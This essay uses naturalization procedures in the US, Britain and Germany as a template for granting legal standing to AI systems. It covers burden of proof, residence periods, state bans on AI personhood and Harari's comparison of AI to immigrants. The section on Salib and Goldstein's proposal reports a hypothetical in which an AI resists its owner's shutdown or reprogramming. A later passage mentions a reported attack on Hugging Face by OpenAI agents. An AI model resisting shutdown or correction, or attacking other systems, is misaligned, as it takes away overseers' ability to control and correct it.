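# Naturalization requirements as a template for granting legal standing to AI systems

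## How naturalization works

Naturalization is the legal process by which a noncitizen becomes a citizen of a country. It normally comes after years of lawful residence. The applicant usually has to show an acceptable record of conduct, some command of the language, some knowledge of the country's history and government, and a willingness to swear or declare loyalty. The legal-information site AllLaw lists the main benefits of U.S. naturalization as access to a passport, the right to vote in public elections, and nearly complete protection from deportation. Naturalized Americans have the same rights as citizens by birth, except that they cannot become president or vice president.

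Naturalization is one of the few procedures in which a state examines evidence about an outsider and then decides whether to grant a fuller set of rights. It could therefore be a model for how a legal system decides which AI systems, if any, should hold rights or duties in their own name. How well the model applies to AI systems depends on what evidence officials ask for at each step and how they use it.

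### One applicant, step by step

A hypothetical nurse became a permanent resident of the United States on October 1, 2021. A permanent resident, or "green card" holder, is a foreigner with a lasting right to live in the country. People must hold this status before they can naturalize, with narrow exceptions, mostly for military service. Under *Aliens and Nationality*, the part of the U.S. Code that covers immigration, the nurse must prove that she entered lawfully, and when, where and how. She can demand her visa and other entry records from the government to help prove this.

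She must then complete a period of continuous residence, normally five years, or three if she is married to a citizen, and spend at least half of it physically inside the country. Lawyers call this the statutory period. Officials will later judge her conduct during it, and they may also look further back.

She can file up to three months early, so her window opened in July 2026. The application, Form N-400, has a long list of questions about her eligibility, marriages, children, any criminal history and willingness to take the oath. Under the U.S. Code's *Nationality Through Naturalization* (2023), she must be at least eighteen, swear to every fact the government considers material, and sign in her own handwriting if she is physically able to write. She cannot withdraw the application without the government's consent.

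The applicant sends the form to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the Department of Homeland Security agency that handles immigration benefits. USCIS then calls her to a biometrics appointment. According to CLINIC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Naturalization Process*, a guide from a legal-aid network, staff at the appointment take her fingerprints, photograph and signature, and she signs an oath reaffirming what she wrote on the form.

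Background checks come next. Since 1952 the statute has provided for a personal investigation in the places where an applicant has lived and worked, unless officials waive it. By 1991 the immigration service had stopped doing these "neighborhood investigations" and relied almost entirely on FBI criminal-history checks and other security checks. USCIS revived them in August 2025. A year later, its policy alert *Investigations and Examinations for Naturalization Eligibility* (2026) added them to the agency's manual, with immediate effect for pending applications. An officer may therefore question the nurse's neighbors and coworkers. She can submit letters of support from citizens outside her family, which USCIS will consider when deciding whether to waive the investigation. The agency argues that neighbors offer "unrehearsed observations" that interviews and documents may miss. It reports having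 carried out "a number of" such investigations since the revival, but it gives no figure and does not describe the findings.

The interview takes place after the criminal checks are complete. According to *Examination of applicant*, the reference site LegalFix's copy of the federal regulation, the nurse must appear in person and may bring a lawyer. Any USCIS officer with the right training can conduct the examination, which covers every factor bearing on her eligibility. The officer takes her testimony under oath and can summon witnesses and documents, and a federal court can enforce the summons.

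During the interview, the officer judges the applicant's spoken English from her answers to the ordinary questions, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The applicant also takes short reading and writing tests and a civics test. The officer must be satisfied that she has good moral character, measured against the average citizen of her community, and that she is "attached to the principles of the Constitution" and well disposed to the country's good order. A finding that she is not deportable does not establish her good moral character. The officer then grants or denies the application and has to give reasons.

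After approval, an applicant becomes a citizen only when she takes the oath of allegiance, normally in person at a public ceremony before an immigration official or a judge. She must keep meeting the residence and character conditions until that day.

### Who has to prove what

Throughout the naturalization process, the applicant must prove that she qualifies, and the government does not have to prove otherwise. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berenyi v. District Director, Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1967).

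Kalman Berenyi was a Hungarian doctor who came to the United States in 1956 and applied for citizenship in 1962. On the form he swore that he had never been a member of the Communist Party or connected with it. Two men who had known him at medical school in Budapest testified for the government. One had seen him at party meetings and had the impression that he was a member. The other recalled a single compulsory study session in 1948, at which he said Berenyi introduced himself as a party member and the group's ideological leader. Berenyi denied it, and his wife and four other witnesses supported him, but the trial judge believed the government's witnesses. The judge denied him citizenship for lying under oath, since false testimony given to obtain an immigration benefit rules out a finding of good moral character. The evidence that Berenyi had belonged to the party within the ten years before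 his application was too weak to exclude him for membership itself.

The Supreme Court upheld the refusal of Berenyi's application by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the applicant is the one asking for something, and that the burden is on him "to show his eligibility for citizenship in every respect." He reasoned that the government has a strong interest in being careful before it grants citizenship because it cannot lightly take it back. Any doubt counts against the applicant. When the government wants to deport a resident or strip someone of citizenship, it bears the burden instead and must present "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence." Stewart conceded in a footnote that the evidence against Berenyi, though enough to deny him citizenship, fell clearly short of what deporting him for party membership would have required.

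Justice William Douglas, writing for the dissenters, thought the finding was plainly wrong even on the majority's terms. He pointed out that most party meetings were open to nonmembers and that students who stayed away risked retribution. Berenyi had served in a Hungarian army unit that fought the Russians in 1956 and then escaped at great personal risk.

The disagreement matters for AI systems because the burden of proof decides cases where the evidence is thin. Evidence about what an AI system is disposed to do is likely to be disputed for some time, so a scheme that copied *Berenyi* would turn away most doubtful candidates. Stewart's justification also depends on the status being hard to withdraw. A legislature that kept the power to cancel an AI system's legal status would have less reason to be so strict in granting it.

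### What a refused applicant can do

The nurse keeps her green card if her application is refused, although a finding in the file might give the government grounds to act against her separately. She can apply again later, and she can contest the decision in two stages.

An applicant who is denied naturalization may ask for a hearing before an immigration officer under the U.S. Code's *Hearings on denials of applications for naturalization* (2009). She can have witnesses summoned, and the government can cross-examine both her and them. Under the rule quoted in LegalFix's *USCIS hearing*, she has thirty days from receiving the denial to request the hearing. USCIS must then schedule the review within 180 days, before a different officer of at least equal grade. That officer can examine her again and affirm the first decision or remake it, in whole or in part.

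If she loses there, she can go to the federal district court where she lives. CustomsMobile, another site that carries the federal regulations, gives the deadline as 120 days from the agency's final determination. The court makes its own findings of fact and law without deferring to the officers, and holds a completely new hearing if she asks. If USCIS reaches no decision within 120 days of her examination, she can also ask the court to decide the matter itself or send it back with instructions.

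### Where the American rules came from

Congress passed the first naturalization law in 1790. It required two years' residence and "good character," and it admitted only "free white person[s]." The Act of 1795 kept the racial limit, raised the residence period to five years and changed the wording to "good moral character." It also introduced the phrases about attachment to the Constitution and good order that officers still apply, and it required applicants to declare to a court, at least three years before applying, that they intended to become citizens. Congress raised the residence period to fourteen years in 1798 and returned it to five in 1802, where the general rule has stayed.

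The racial limit lasted much longer than the fourteen-year rule. Congress opened naturalization to people of African descent in 1870 but did not remove the last racial bars until 1952, when it provided that nobody may be denied the right to naturalize because of race or sex, or because they are married. For more than a century and a half, then, applicants had to belong to an eligible class before their residence or conduct was considered. The racial test is gone, but any such procedure still limits who can apply, and that limit would be the first obstacle for an AI system.

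For most of the history of U.S. naturalization, judges decided whether to grant citizenship. Courts read the law strictly. In 1917, for example, the Supreme Court held that the government could cancel a man's citizenship because the judge had held his final hearing in chambers instead of open court. Congress transferred the power to naturalize to the executive branch in 1990, and courts stopped taking new petitions in October 1991. The statute still names the Attorney General as the sole authority, but in practice USCIS officers have made the decisions since the reorganization that created the Department of Homeland Security.

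### Britain, Germany and citizens by birth

Britain and Germany have similar requirements for naturalization but give officials different amounts of discretion. A British applicant normally needs five years' residence, or three if married to a British citizen, and must already have settled status, the rough equivalent of a green card. The applicant must also be of good character, show knowledge of the language, pass the Life in the UK test, and make an oath and pledge at a ceremony. The Home Secretary has discretion over the grant even when an applicant meets the requirements, and a refused applicant has no ordinary right of appeal and must ask for reconsideration or seek judicial review. In Germany, state and local authorities decide, and Parliament cut the standard wait from eight years to five in 2024. The conditions include language, a civics test, self-support, a clean or nearly clean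 criminal record, and a commitment to the constitutional order. An applicant who meets them has a legal right to citizenship and can enforce it in the administrative courts. German law relies on the criminal record and the constitutional commitment instead of a general finding of "good character" like the British and American ones, so a scheme for AI systems could also do without a character test.

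People who are citizens from birth face none of these requirements. They acquire citizenship through a parent or their place of birth, and nobody tests their English, checks their record or asks their neighbors about them. An American by birth who could not pass the civics test, or who has committed a crime that would bar the nurse, is still a citizen. The requirements are conditions of entry for outsiders, and they do not describe citizens in general or list the qualities that make someone fit to hold rights. Before she applied, the nurse already had many rights as a permanent resident, including the rights to own property, sign contracts and go to court.

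### The AI terms

No AI system could file a Form N-400 today, because the statute is open only to persons the government has admitted for permanent residence. Considering whether some version of the procedure could apply to AI requires a few technical terms. A *model* is a trained AI program, essentially a very large file of numbers that a developer has adjusted by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it until it produces useful output. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each dealing with a different person and, unless someone connects them, without access to what the others are doing. An *agent* is an instance that someone has set up to pursue a goal with tools, for example by searching the web, sending email or writing and running code. *Retraining* means adjusting the numbers again. It can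 change how the model behaves, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend, and the product may keep its old name. A human applicant's fingerprints tie five years of records to one body, and the person who takes the oath is the person the officer interviewed. For an AI system, someone would first have to decide whether the applicant is the model, a single instance or an agent, and whether a record from before retraining still counts.

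## What legal standing for an AI system would mean

Once officials have settled whether the applicant is a model, an instance or an agent, a legislature still has to decide what the applicant could receive. Legal standing can be any recognized status that lets an entity hold rights or duties in its own name, and proposals for AI systems vary widely in how much they would grant. Some writers would let an AI system own property and sign contracts, as a company does. Others would have the state treat certain future systems as it treats human beings, and a few writers discuss citizenship.

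Today's AI systems have no legal standing. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold neither. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has addressed the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person to hold liable, because the object itself can't be. A dog's owner pays for the bite, for example, and in lawsuits over self-driving cars, courts weigh what the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain did.

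This works less well when an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, because it may be hard to find a person at fault. Legal scholars call this problem the "responsibility gap." Alexander and colleagues take it seriously, but they expect that treating today's chatbots as persons would cause more confusion than it would resolve.

### Economic rights on the corporate model

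The most developed case for limited standing is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries.

The argument concerns future systems that are at least as capable as people at most economically valuable work, can carry out long plans, and have goals that do not quite match anyone else's. Under current law, such a system would belong to the company that built it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, the company would do better to shut it down or reprogram it and run one whose goals overlapped by 80 percent. The system could not reach its goals once it was off, so it would have reason to resist. The two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best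 by disabling the other, whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein think two obvious remedies would fail. Threats of punishment add little when the system already expects its owner to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, because people might not keep it as AI systems grew more capable.

Contracts work better because both parties gain from each exchange. People might supply computing power, for example, and get a cancer cure in return. A single agreement not to destroy each other would be useless, since a destroyed party could not sue, but many small bargains give each side a reason to keep the other around. Suppose, for illustration, that destroying the other side is worth 100 and a year of trade is worth 10. Peace is then the better choice only for a party that expects trade to last more than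 ten years. An AI system that expected its owner to reprogram it next month would have little to lose, so the proposal depends heavily on what owners could still do to a system that held these rights.

The precedent is the corporation, which already has all three rights without being human. Salib and Goldstein consider political rights such as voting "probably superfluous." The corporate model lets the government withdraw legal standing, because a state creates a company by registering it and can dissolve it. Courts can also hold the people behind a company liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

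The AI system itself might not become the legal person. Alexander and colleagues compare it with a river. Several countries have created legal persons for rivers, but in each case the person is an organization with humans appointed to act for it, and the river is still an object. A legislature could likewise create a company-like body to hold property and answer lawsuits in connection with a particular AI system.

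### Natural personhood, and recognizing a status instead of granting it

Human beings are legal persons on a different basis. A birth certificate records that a person exists rather than creating one, and international lawyers call the result legal identity. It gives people access to protections such as the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery, which governments cannot withdraw at will.

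The difference between granting a status and recognizing one is clearest when officials refuse. A registrar who turns down a new company wrongs no company, because none exists yet, but a registrar who refuses to record a newborn makes it hard for her to claim rights she already has. Legislators considering whether to grant a status can ask what would be useful to everyone else, while officials deciding whether to recognize one must settle a question of fact, and can get it wrong. The same distinction applies when a status is withdrawn. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a state can block someone's rights by withdrawing her legal identity, but cannot stop her from being a person.

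Alexander and colleagues warn against treating corporate personhood as a first step toward human personhood. A company never becomes a natural person, however well it behaves. This fits poorly with any scheme modeled on naturalization, in which an applicant earns a better status through years of good conduct.

They still think states should recognize a small class of future AI systems as natural persons. They argue from the coherence of the law and assume nothing about AI welfare. They expect that people will grow attached to companion robots and want to marry them, leave them money or set them free, and nobody can do any of that with an object. This argument seems insufficient, because the law already accommodates attachments to property. Many people love their dogs, and American states let owners set up trusts for a pet's care while the dog remains property. Legislators could write special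 rules for robots too. The case is stronger for a system that could run its own affairs and contest its own treatment. The criteria that Alexander and Simon have since suggested, which include autonomy and the ability to keep promises, describe such a system. They judge that current language models do not qualify.

Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artifact that is a human being's peer, and that giving any artifact legal personhood would therefore damage justice and democracy. Alexander and colleagues see no contradiction in an artificial natural person. On their reading, "natural" means that the person does not exist by legal convention, and a manufactured thing could meet that condition. Bryson's objection to things that people can manufacture and quickly replicate is stronger, because replication is a serious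 difficulty for any residence period.

Natural personhood would also make it harder to shut a system down. Alexander and Simon list several prominent critics who fear this, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They answer that governments already confine people for public safety, through quarantine or pretrial detention, as long as they follow due process. Switching an AI system off while saving its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its current state would resemble detention, and only deleting it would resemble death. An emergency would leave no time for a hearing, though, so a government would need rules for suspending a system first and hearing its case afterward. Companies don't raise this problem, because the state can already dissolve them.

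### Citizenship

Citizenship adds membership in a political community to legal personhood. Jaynes (2019), in *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence*, assumes that countries will one day give citizenship to artificial beings and asks what rights they would need. He starts with physical needs, such as electric power, cooling and shelter from dust and water. He calls citizenship "the exception to the rule" and suggests that a machine could claim civil liberties, except perhaps a limited few, only as a citizen of some country. That reverses the usual order, in which legal personhood comes before citizenship.

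Jaynes's example is Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen. Soon afterward, Tokyo's Shibuya ward gave a form of residency to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy.

Neither case is much of a precedent. In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), Zoltan Istvan called Sophia's citizenship a publicity stunt, although he expected later cases to be serious. Another contributor complained that the Saudi authorities did not seem to understand that citizenship implies personhood and basic individual rights. Saudi women could not yet legally drive when the government announced Sophia's citizenship.

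### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that Alexander helped write, counts similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Four states have enacted theirs: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024, and more recently Tennessee. Idaho's law, passed before ChatGPT was released, dealt with AI almost in passing. Its supporters mainly worried about legal rights for animals and the environment, and the law also ruled out personhood for those and for inanimate objects.

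Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from actions such as marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human.

The laws change little for now, because AI systems have no rights in those states. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own. They could matter more later, because state law governs most contracts, property and injury claims in the United States, and a state ban would directly block the economic rights that Salib and Goldstein want. Naturalization, however, is a federal matter, and no state legislature can bind Congress on it.

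AI Frontiers opposes the bans but gives the arguments for them. Companies might use an AI system's personhood to escape blame for harms they caused. An AI system with property and contract rights could accumulate wealth and power at human expense. If AI systems could vote, one company could create a huge number of voters.

The commentary opposes the bans because legislators do not yet know enough. Legal status might make a capable AI agent easier to control, since a court could seize any money or computing power the agent owned. Scientists also disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious, and a statute will not settle the question. The commentary objects that recent bills conflate corporate and natural personhood, and it prefers narrow prohibitions, such as on AI voting or on marriage between humans and AI systems.

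The complaint about confusion is fair. The complaint that the bans lock in a decision is weaker, because a legislature can repeal its own statute. Revoking natural personhood once the state had recognized it, or taking back property that AI systems had spent ten years accumulating, would be far harder. The risk of making an irreversible choice is therefore at least as strong a reason to delay granting rights as to delay banning them. According to AI Frontiers, the bans also do not address whether AI agents may run a corporation, so someone might get much of the effect of AI personhood by putting agents in charge of an ordinary company.

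### AI systems as immigrants

Harari brought the comparison between AI systems and immigrants to a wide audience in January 2026, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) includes a transcript. Harari told his audience that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis caused by "millions of AIs" that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but would also take jobs, change the culture, and probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. He doubted that those charges were true of all human immigrants but said they would "definitely be true" of AI immigrants.

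He then asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognize these immigrants as legal persons. Corporations, rivers and Hindu gods already have that status in some places, he said, but human executives or trustees make the decisions for them. AI systems could soon make their own decisions. He also warned that one country's choice would put pressure on others. If the United States allowed AI systems to run companies, every other government would have to decide whether to let those companies in.

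*Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* reports that Harari went further in another Davos interview and called for such a ban. It appeared in Future of Citizenship, a newsletter that shares its name with the research laboratory Alexander co-founded. The newsletter's reply agrees with Harari that corporate personality fits AI badly because it was a device for groups of human beings. In medieval Europe, a bale of hay that fell on someone could itself be guilty. Modern courts blame the owner of the hay or the barn, which works because hay does nothing on its own. The newsletter describes AI as "an intelligent, autonomous bale of hay" and argues that a ban would leave the law with no answer to it. The reply does not address the immigrant comparison.

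Harari later repeated the comparison to the journalist Ezra Klein. *Sounding Off*, in the newsletter fullofnoises, describes it as interesting but probably not original to him. By September 2026 opponents of AI on the American right were using it too. That month Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, debated the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale in Dallas. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* quotes Allen calling the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who have "already broken out and invaded other companies." He was referring to the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* counts five uses of the phrase during the debate and quotes Allen likening a data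 center to a mosque in a neighborhood that does not want one.

Harari and Allen both compare AI to immigrants to alarm people, and neither proposes a path to citizenship for AI systems. But countries do admit some immigrants, watch how they behave, and offer a fuller status to those who meet the conditions. Someone who takes the comparison seriously could ask why the same procedure should not apply to AI.

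### The argument for a naturalization template

The argument has three premises:

1. A state can reasonably admit newcomers whose conduct it does not know, after a period of observation.
2. AI systems are newcomers of this kind.
3. The naturalization tests would measure in AI systems what they measure in people.

If all three claims hold, a state could use a version of naturalization to decide which AI systems receive legal standing. Whether the tests would measure the same things in AI systems as in people depends on the details of each requirement, from residence to the oath. The claims about observation and about newcomers can be assessed separately.

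More than two centuries of American practice show that countries can live with the observation procedure, but not that observation keeps them safe. Citizens by birth go through no observation, and the country deals with the dangerous ones through police, courts and lawsuits. The nurse from the earlier example is subject to the same laws before and after her oath, and a prosecutor can charge her with fraud at either time. Five years of observation adds a modest filter to these safeguards.

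Most of the other things a state relies on with people are missing for an AI system. A court cannot jail it, and cannot fine it if it owns nothing. The state would therefore have to rely much more on observation than it does with people, unless the system first had property to lose, as Salib and Goldstein propose. A state can deport a foreigner who commits a serious crime, but an AI system has no country to be sent back to, and one that was refused standing would go back to being its developer's property.

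As the reasoning in *Berenyi* implied, the amount of observation a state needs also depends on how easily it can reverse its decision. States register companies without observing them first, partly because they can dissolve them later. So the case for a long probation is strong for citizenship or natural personhood, but fairly weak for a narrow right to hold property, which a legislature could cancel.

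AI systems are newcomers in the sense that matters most to Harari, because they are arriving in workplaces and homes in large numbers and even their developers cannot always predict what they will do. But the nurse had a life, a nationality and a legal record before she came, and she applied for herself. An AI system begins as somebody's product, and its owner may fill in the form and may profit if it gets rights. It is also already in use, answering questions and writing code, so no official examined it at a border before the observation began.

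Officials would also face different unknowns with an AI system than with a human applicant. An officer who interviews the nurse knows little about her but a great deal about human beings, and can guess from five years of steady work and paid taxes how she will behave over the next five. A developer can put an AI system through the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a nurse, but nobody has decades of experience with what such a record predicts once the system has new powers. Observation might still work for AI systems, but showing that would take evidence about AI systems, because the human record does not supply any.

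### What a naturalization applicant already has

Even if both claims were sound, there would be a larger objection. Everyone who applies for naturalization is already a legal person. With her green card, the nurse could already own property, make contracts and go to court, and she would keep those rights if her application were refused. Naturalization would only add membership, and it has never turned an object into a person. An AI system lacks the rights the nurse had before she applied, so a procedure copied from naturalization would leave out the earlier step of making it a legal person.

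Defenders of the template can reply that they want to borrow its method, so the statute itself does not need to fit. A legislature could use residence, character checks and tests to decide who becomes a legal person, even though no country has used them that way. Alexander and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that AI systems could gain recognition through roughly the procedures we might follow "if extraterrestrials sought refuge on our planet." Extraterrestrial refugees would be true newcomers whose conduct was unknown and whose legal status was unsettled.

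But a character test is an odd way to recognize natural persons. Officials recognize newborn babies as persons, and they continue to recognize murderers. Someone's record may determine whether she can become a citizen, but not whether she is a person. Alexander and Simon include an inclination to act morally among their proposed criteria, so on their view conduct could be evidence that something is the right kind of being, though this is a stricter condition than human beings have to meet.

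Some writers cite the end of slavery as a precedent because enslaved people went from property to citizens. Lawrence Solum, whose 1992 article is an early landmark in the legal debate, felt that refusing AI systems rights was "akin to" the reasoning of slave owners. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, notes that he finally rejected the comparison. Whatever its merits, the comparison does not support the naturalization template, because enslaved people had always been persons, and the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments ended slavery and made those born in the country citizens without requiring an examination.

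### A child, a stateless adult and a company

A child born in the country is like an AI system in that other people brought her into existence and she has no past conduct to examine. She holds rights from the start, though, and her parents or a guardian exercise them for her until she can. She has those rights because she is human, and an AI system is not. If the likeness were close enough to carry legal weight, it would also make a model trained in Texas a citizen by birth, with no test required.

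Stateless adults are people whom no country accepts as its nationals. They have no consulate to call and often no country to return to, much like an AI system that had broken with its developer. International law asks governments to make naturalization easier for stateless people because they are already persons before the law, with human rights that do not depend on nationality. An AI system would be in the same legal position only if some state had recognized it as a natural person but no state had made it a citizen. Naturalization would then fit it quite well. No AI system is in that position now, and Alexander and Simon, who have considered how one could get there, do not think current language models qualify.

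The company is the closest of the three. Like an AI system, it is something people made for their own purposes, and a state can give it as many or as few rights as seem useful without deciding whether it has feelings. But a company acts through people, who fear prison and can lose their savings, while the appeal of an AI agent is that it can act without people. That is a good reason to observe an AI system for some period before it holds property in its own name. This would be a new requirement, since founding an ordinary company usually takes little more than a form and a fee.

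## The residence period

A state that wanted to observe an AI system before giving it legal standing would have to decide how long to do so. It could look to naturalization law, which requires five years of residence in the United States and between five and ten in most of Europe. But lawmakers chose these periods for human beings, and the periods serve several purposes, only some of which make sense for an AI system.

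### Five years in the United States

The nurse who became a permanent resident in October 2021 must meet one condition on where her home is and another on how many days she spends in the country. Under govinfo's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality*, the official printing of the statute, her five years of continuous residence must include three months in the state or immigration district where she files. USCIS's *Physical Presence*, a chapter of the agency's manual, sets the minimum time in the country at thirty months, or 913 days. Officers count both the day she leaves and the day she returns as days in the country. If she were married to a citizen, the minimum would be eighteen months out of three years, under USCIS's *Spouses of U.S. Citizens*.

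The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Residence in the United States* (2012), defines an applicant's residence as her "principal actual dwelling place," regardless of her intentions. If she lived in Manila but thought of Ohio as home, her residence would still be Manila.

An applicant's trips abroad of six months or less normally do not break her residence. Officers can still conclude from many short trips that she lives somewhere else, a power that USCIS spelled out in 2015, according to ILRC (2020), a legal resource center for immigration lawyers. If she is away for more than six months but less than a year, officers presume that she broke her residence, but she can rebut this with evidence. She could show that she kept her American job, that her family stayed behind, that she could return to her house at any time, or that she took no work abroad. An absence of a year or more breaks her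 residence regardless of such evidence, unless an exception applies.

Suppose she had spent fourteen months in Manila caring for her father and returned on January 1, 2024. The regulation would let her apply again four years and one day after her return, on January 2, 2028. The five years before that date would include 364 days of her absence, which is less than a year but more than six months. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS clarifies effect of breaks in continuity of residence*, USCIS has required applicants in her position to overcome the presumption as well since February 2020. If she waited roughly six months longer, less than six months of the absence would fall within the five-year window, and the presumption would no longer apply.

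Congress lets people who work abroad for the U.S. government, an American research institution or an American company engaged in foreign trade keep their continuous residence if they first spent an uninterrupted year in the country. Only those who work for the government are also excused from the physical-presence rule. Priests, missionaries and nuns can count religious work overseas as time spent in the United States. Up to five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security can naturalize after one year.

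On December 30, 2005, six weeks before the Winter Olympics, Congress cut the residence period to three years for certain immigrants of extraordinary ability who needed citizenship to represent the United States at an international event. The exception expired two days later.

In most of these cases an American institution already knows the applicant and can vouch for her, so Congress accepts its knowledge in place of part of the residence period. An AI system's developer would also know it well, but the developer may profit from the grant of legal standing, so officials could not give its word the same weight.

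### Five to ten years in Europe

The European Convention on Nationality, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, requires countries that join it to let lawful long-term residents naturalize, with no more than ten years' residence before they can apply. Germany, Austria and Portugal have joined, but Britain, Spain and Switzerland have not. Spain and Switzerland still require ten years, though Spain lets citizens of most Latin American countries apply after two. France requires five years, and Italy requires ten for most people from outside the European Union.

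Several countries have changed their residence periods since 2024 or tried to, mostly to lengthen them. Finland raised its period from five years to eight in October 2024, and a Swedish government inquiry proposed the same increase in January 2025. Portugal's parliament voted in October 2025 to move from five years to ten, or seven for citizens of the EU and of Portuguese-speaking countries, but the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law in December and sent it back. Germany cut its general period to five years in 2024 and created a three-year track for unusually well-integrated applicants, but the next government abolished that track in October 2025. Italy held a referendum in June 2025 on halving its ten-year period, but only about 30 percent of voters took part, and the result required a turnout of more than half to be valid.

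Italy's ordinary residence period for naturalization is twice as long as France's, and nothing about the applicants explains the difference. Each period is a political compromise over immigration, so a legislature that copied one for AI systems would be adopting a number chosen without them in mind.

### Probationary citizenship and earned settlement

Britain has twice tried to make the length of the waiting period depend on what the migrant does during it. Gordon Brown's government made the first attempt with the *Borders, Citizenship and Immigration Act 2009*. A migrant worker would have moved from a temporary visa to a new status, probationary citizenship, and then to full citizenship. This would have taken eight years, or six with approved unpaid work in the community. Family members would have needed five years, or three with the unpaid work. Applicants could not have spent more than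 ninety days of any year abroad, and those admitted to probationary citizenship for a job would have had to stay in work throughout.

The scheme never started. Theresa May, Home Secretary in the coalition government that took office in 2010, considered it too complicated and bureaucratic and declined to bring it in. Parliament repealed two of its main sections in June 2022, but a March 2024 printing of the *Borders, Citizenship and Immigration Act 2009* still contained the section with the six- and eight-year periods.

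The second attempt concerns settlement, which most migrants can now apply for after five years. In the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026), the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, complained that the state grants it "largely on the basis of time served." She announced the replacement, earned settlement, on November 2, 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 200,000 responses.

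The standard wait for settlement will be ten years. According to the Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026), the highest earners will be able to settle after three. People who earn more than £50,271, along with some doctors, nurses and teachers, will qualify after five. Those who have broken immigration rules will wait at least twenty years, and refugees who arrive by small boat could wait thirty. Everyone will need a clean criminal record, good English, no debt to the government and a history of National Insurance contributions, the payroll tax that funds state pensions. The government had considered cutting the wait for volunteers by three to five years, a larger reduction than the 2009 Act would have made, but Financial Express' *UK settlement rules change* reports that it dropped the idea.

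None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Richmond Chambers' *Earned Settlement* (2026), a barristers' briefing dated December 1, describes the plan as intended policy without a full timetable. In *Making sense of the government's earned settlement plans* (2026), the migrants' rights charity Right to Remain expected the first rules to come in December and take effect in January 2027, with more to follow in 2027 and 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *Tactics For Dealing With The Earned Settlement Policy* (2026) that ministers had until December 17, when Parliament rose for Christmas, to lay any rules before Parliament that year. The firm also expects a matching policy of "earned citizenship." In correspondence published in its *Routes to Settlement* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee complained that the government's slowness had left migrants unable to make major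 decisions about their lives.

Most people must hold settlement for another year before they can apply for citizenship. A migrant on the standard route would therefore become a citizen after about eleven years. This is longer than the European convention would allow if Britain had signed it.

Mahmood's complaint about "time served" assumes that years mean little in themselves, and she has a point, but her own scheme uses them mainly to penalize or reward applicants. The three-year route is a reward, while the extra years for a refugee who arrives by boat are a penalty, because officials will not know her any better in her thirtieth year on account of how she arrived. A similar scale for AI systems would be easy to abuse, because a developer could shorten a system's wait by paying tax on its supposed earnings.

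### What the years are for

People who defend a waiting period give it five purposes. It can provide evidence of how the applicant behaves, let her form social ties, give her time to learn about the country, show her commitment, because waiting is a sacrifice, and encourage good behavior, because she has something to lose. For the nurse, one waiting period serves all five purposes, so naturalization law rarely needs to separate them, but for an AI system each has to be considered separately.

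The justification for the residence period that is most generous to applicants is based on social ties. The political theorist Joseph Carens argues in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013) that people become members of a society by living in it. They make friends, raise children and build their lives there, and after enough years the state owes them citizenship, whether or not they could pass its tests. Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, proposes in *The Birthright Lottery* (2009) that a genuine connection to a country should count toward citizenship as birthplace and descent do. She has also compared settled migrants with squatters, who can gain title to land by occupying it for long enough without the owner removing them. If Carens and Shachar are right, each year of residence strengthens an applicant's claim, and a government must justify making her wait longer.

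An AI system can acquire ties of a kind. A companion chatbot might have millions of users within months, and many of them would be upset to lose it. But Carens's argument depends on what uprooting would do to the migrant, and nobody has shown that a chatbot has a life that could be disrupted. A legislature could address the users' distress by requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing the product, without granting the system any rights. Counting ties toward legal standing would also reward efforts to make people dependent on AI systems, because the systems whose developers had worked hardest at this would qualify first.

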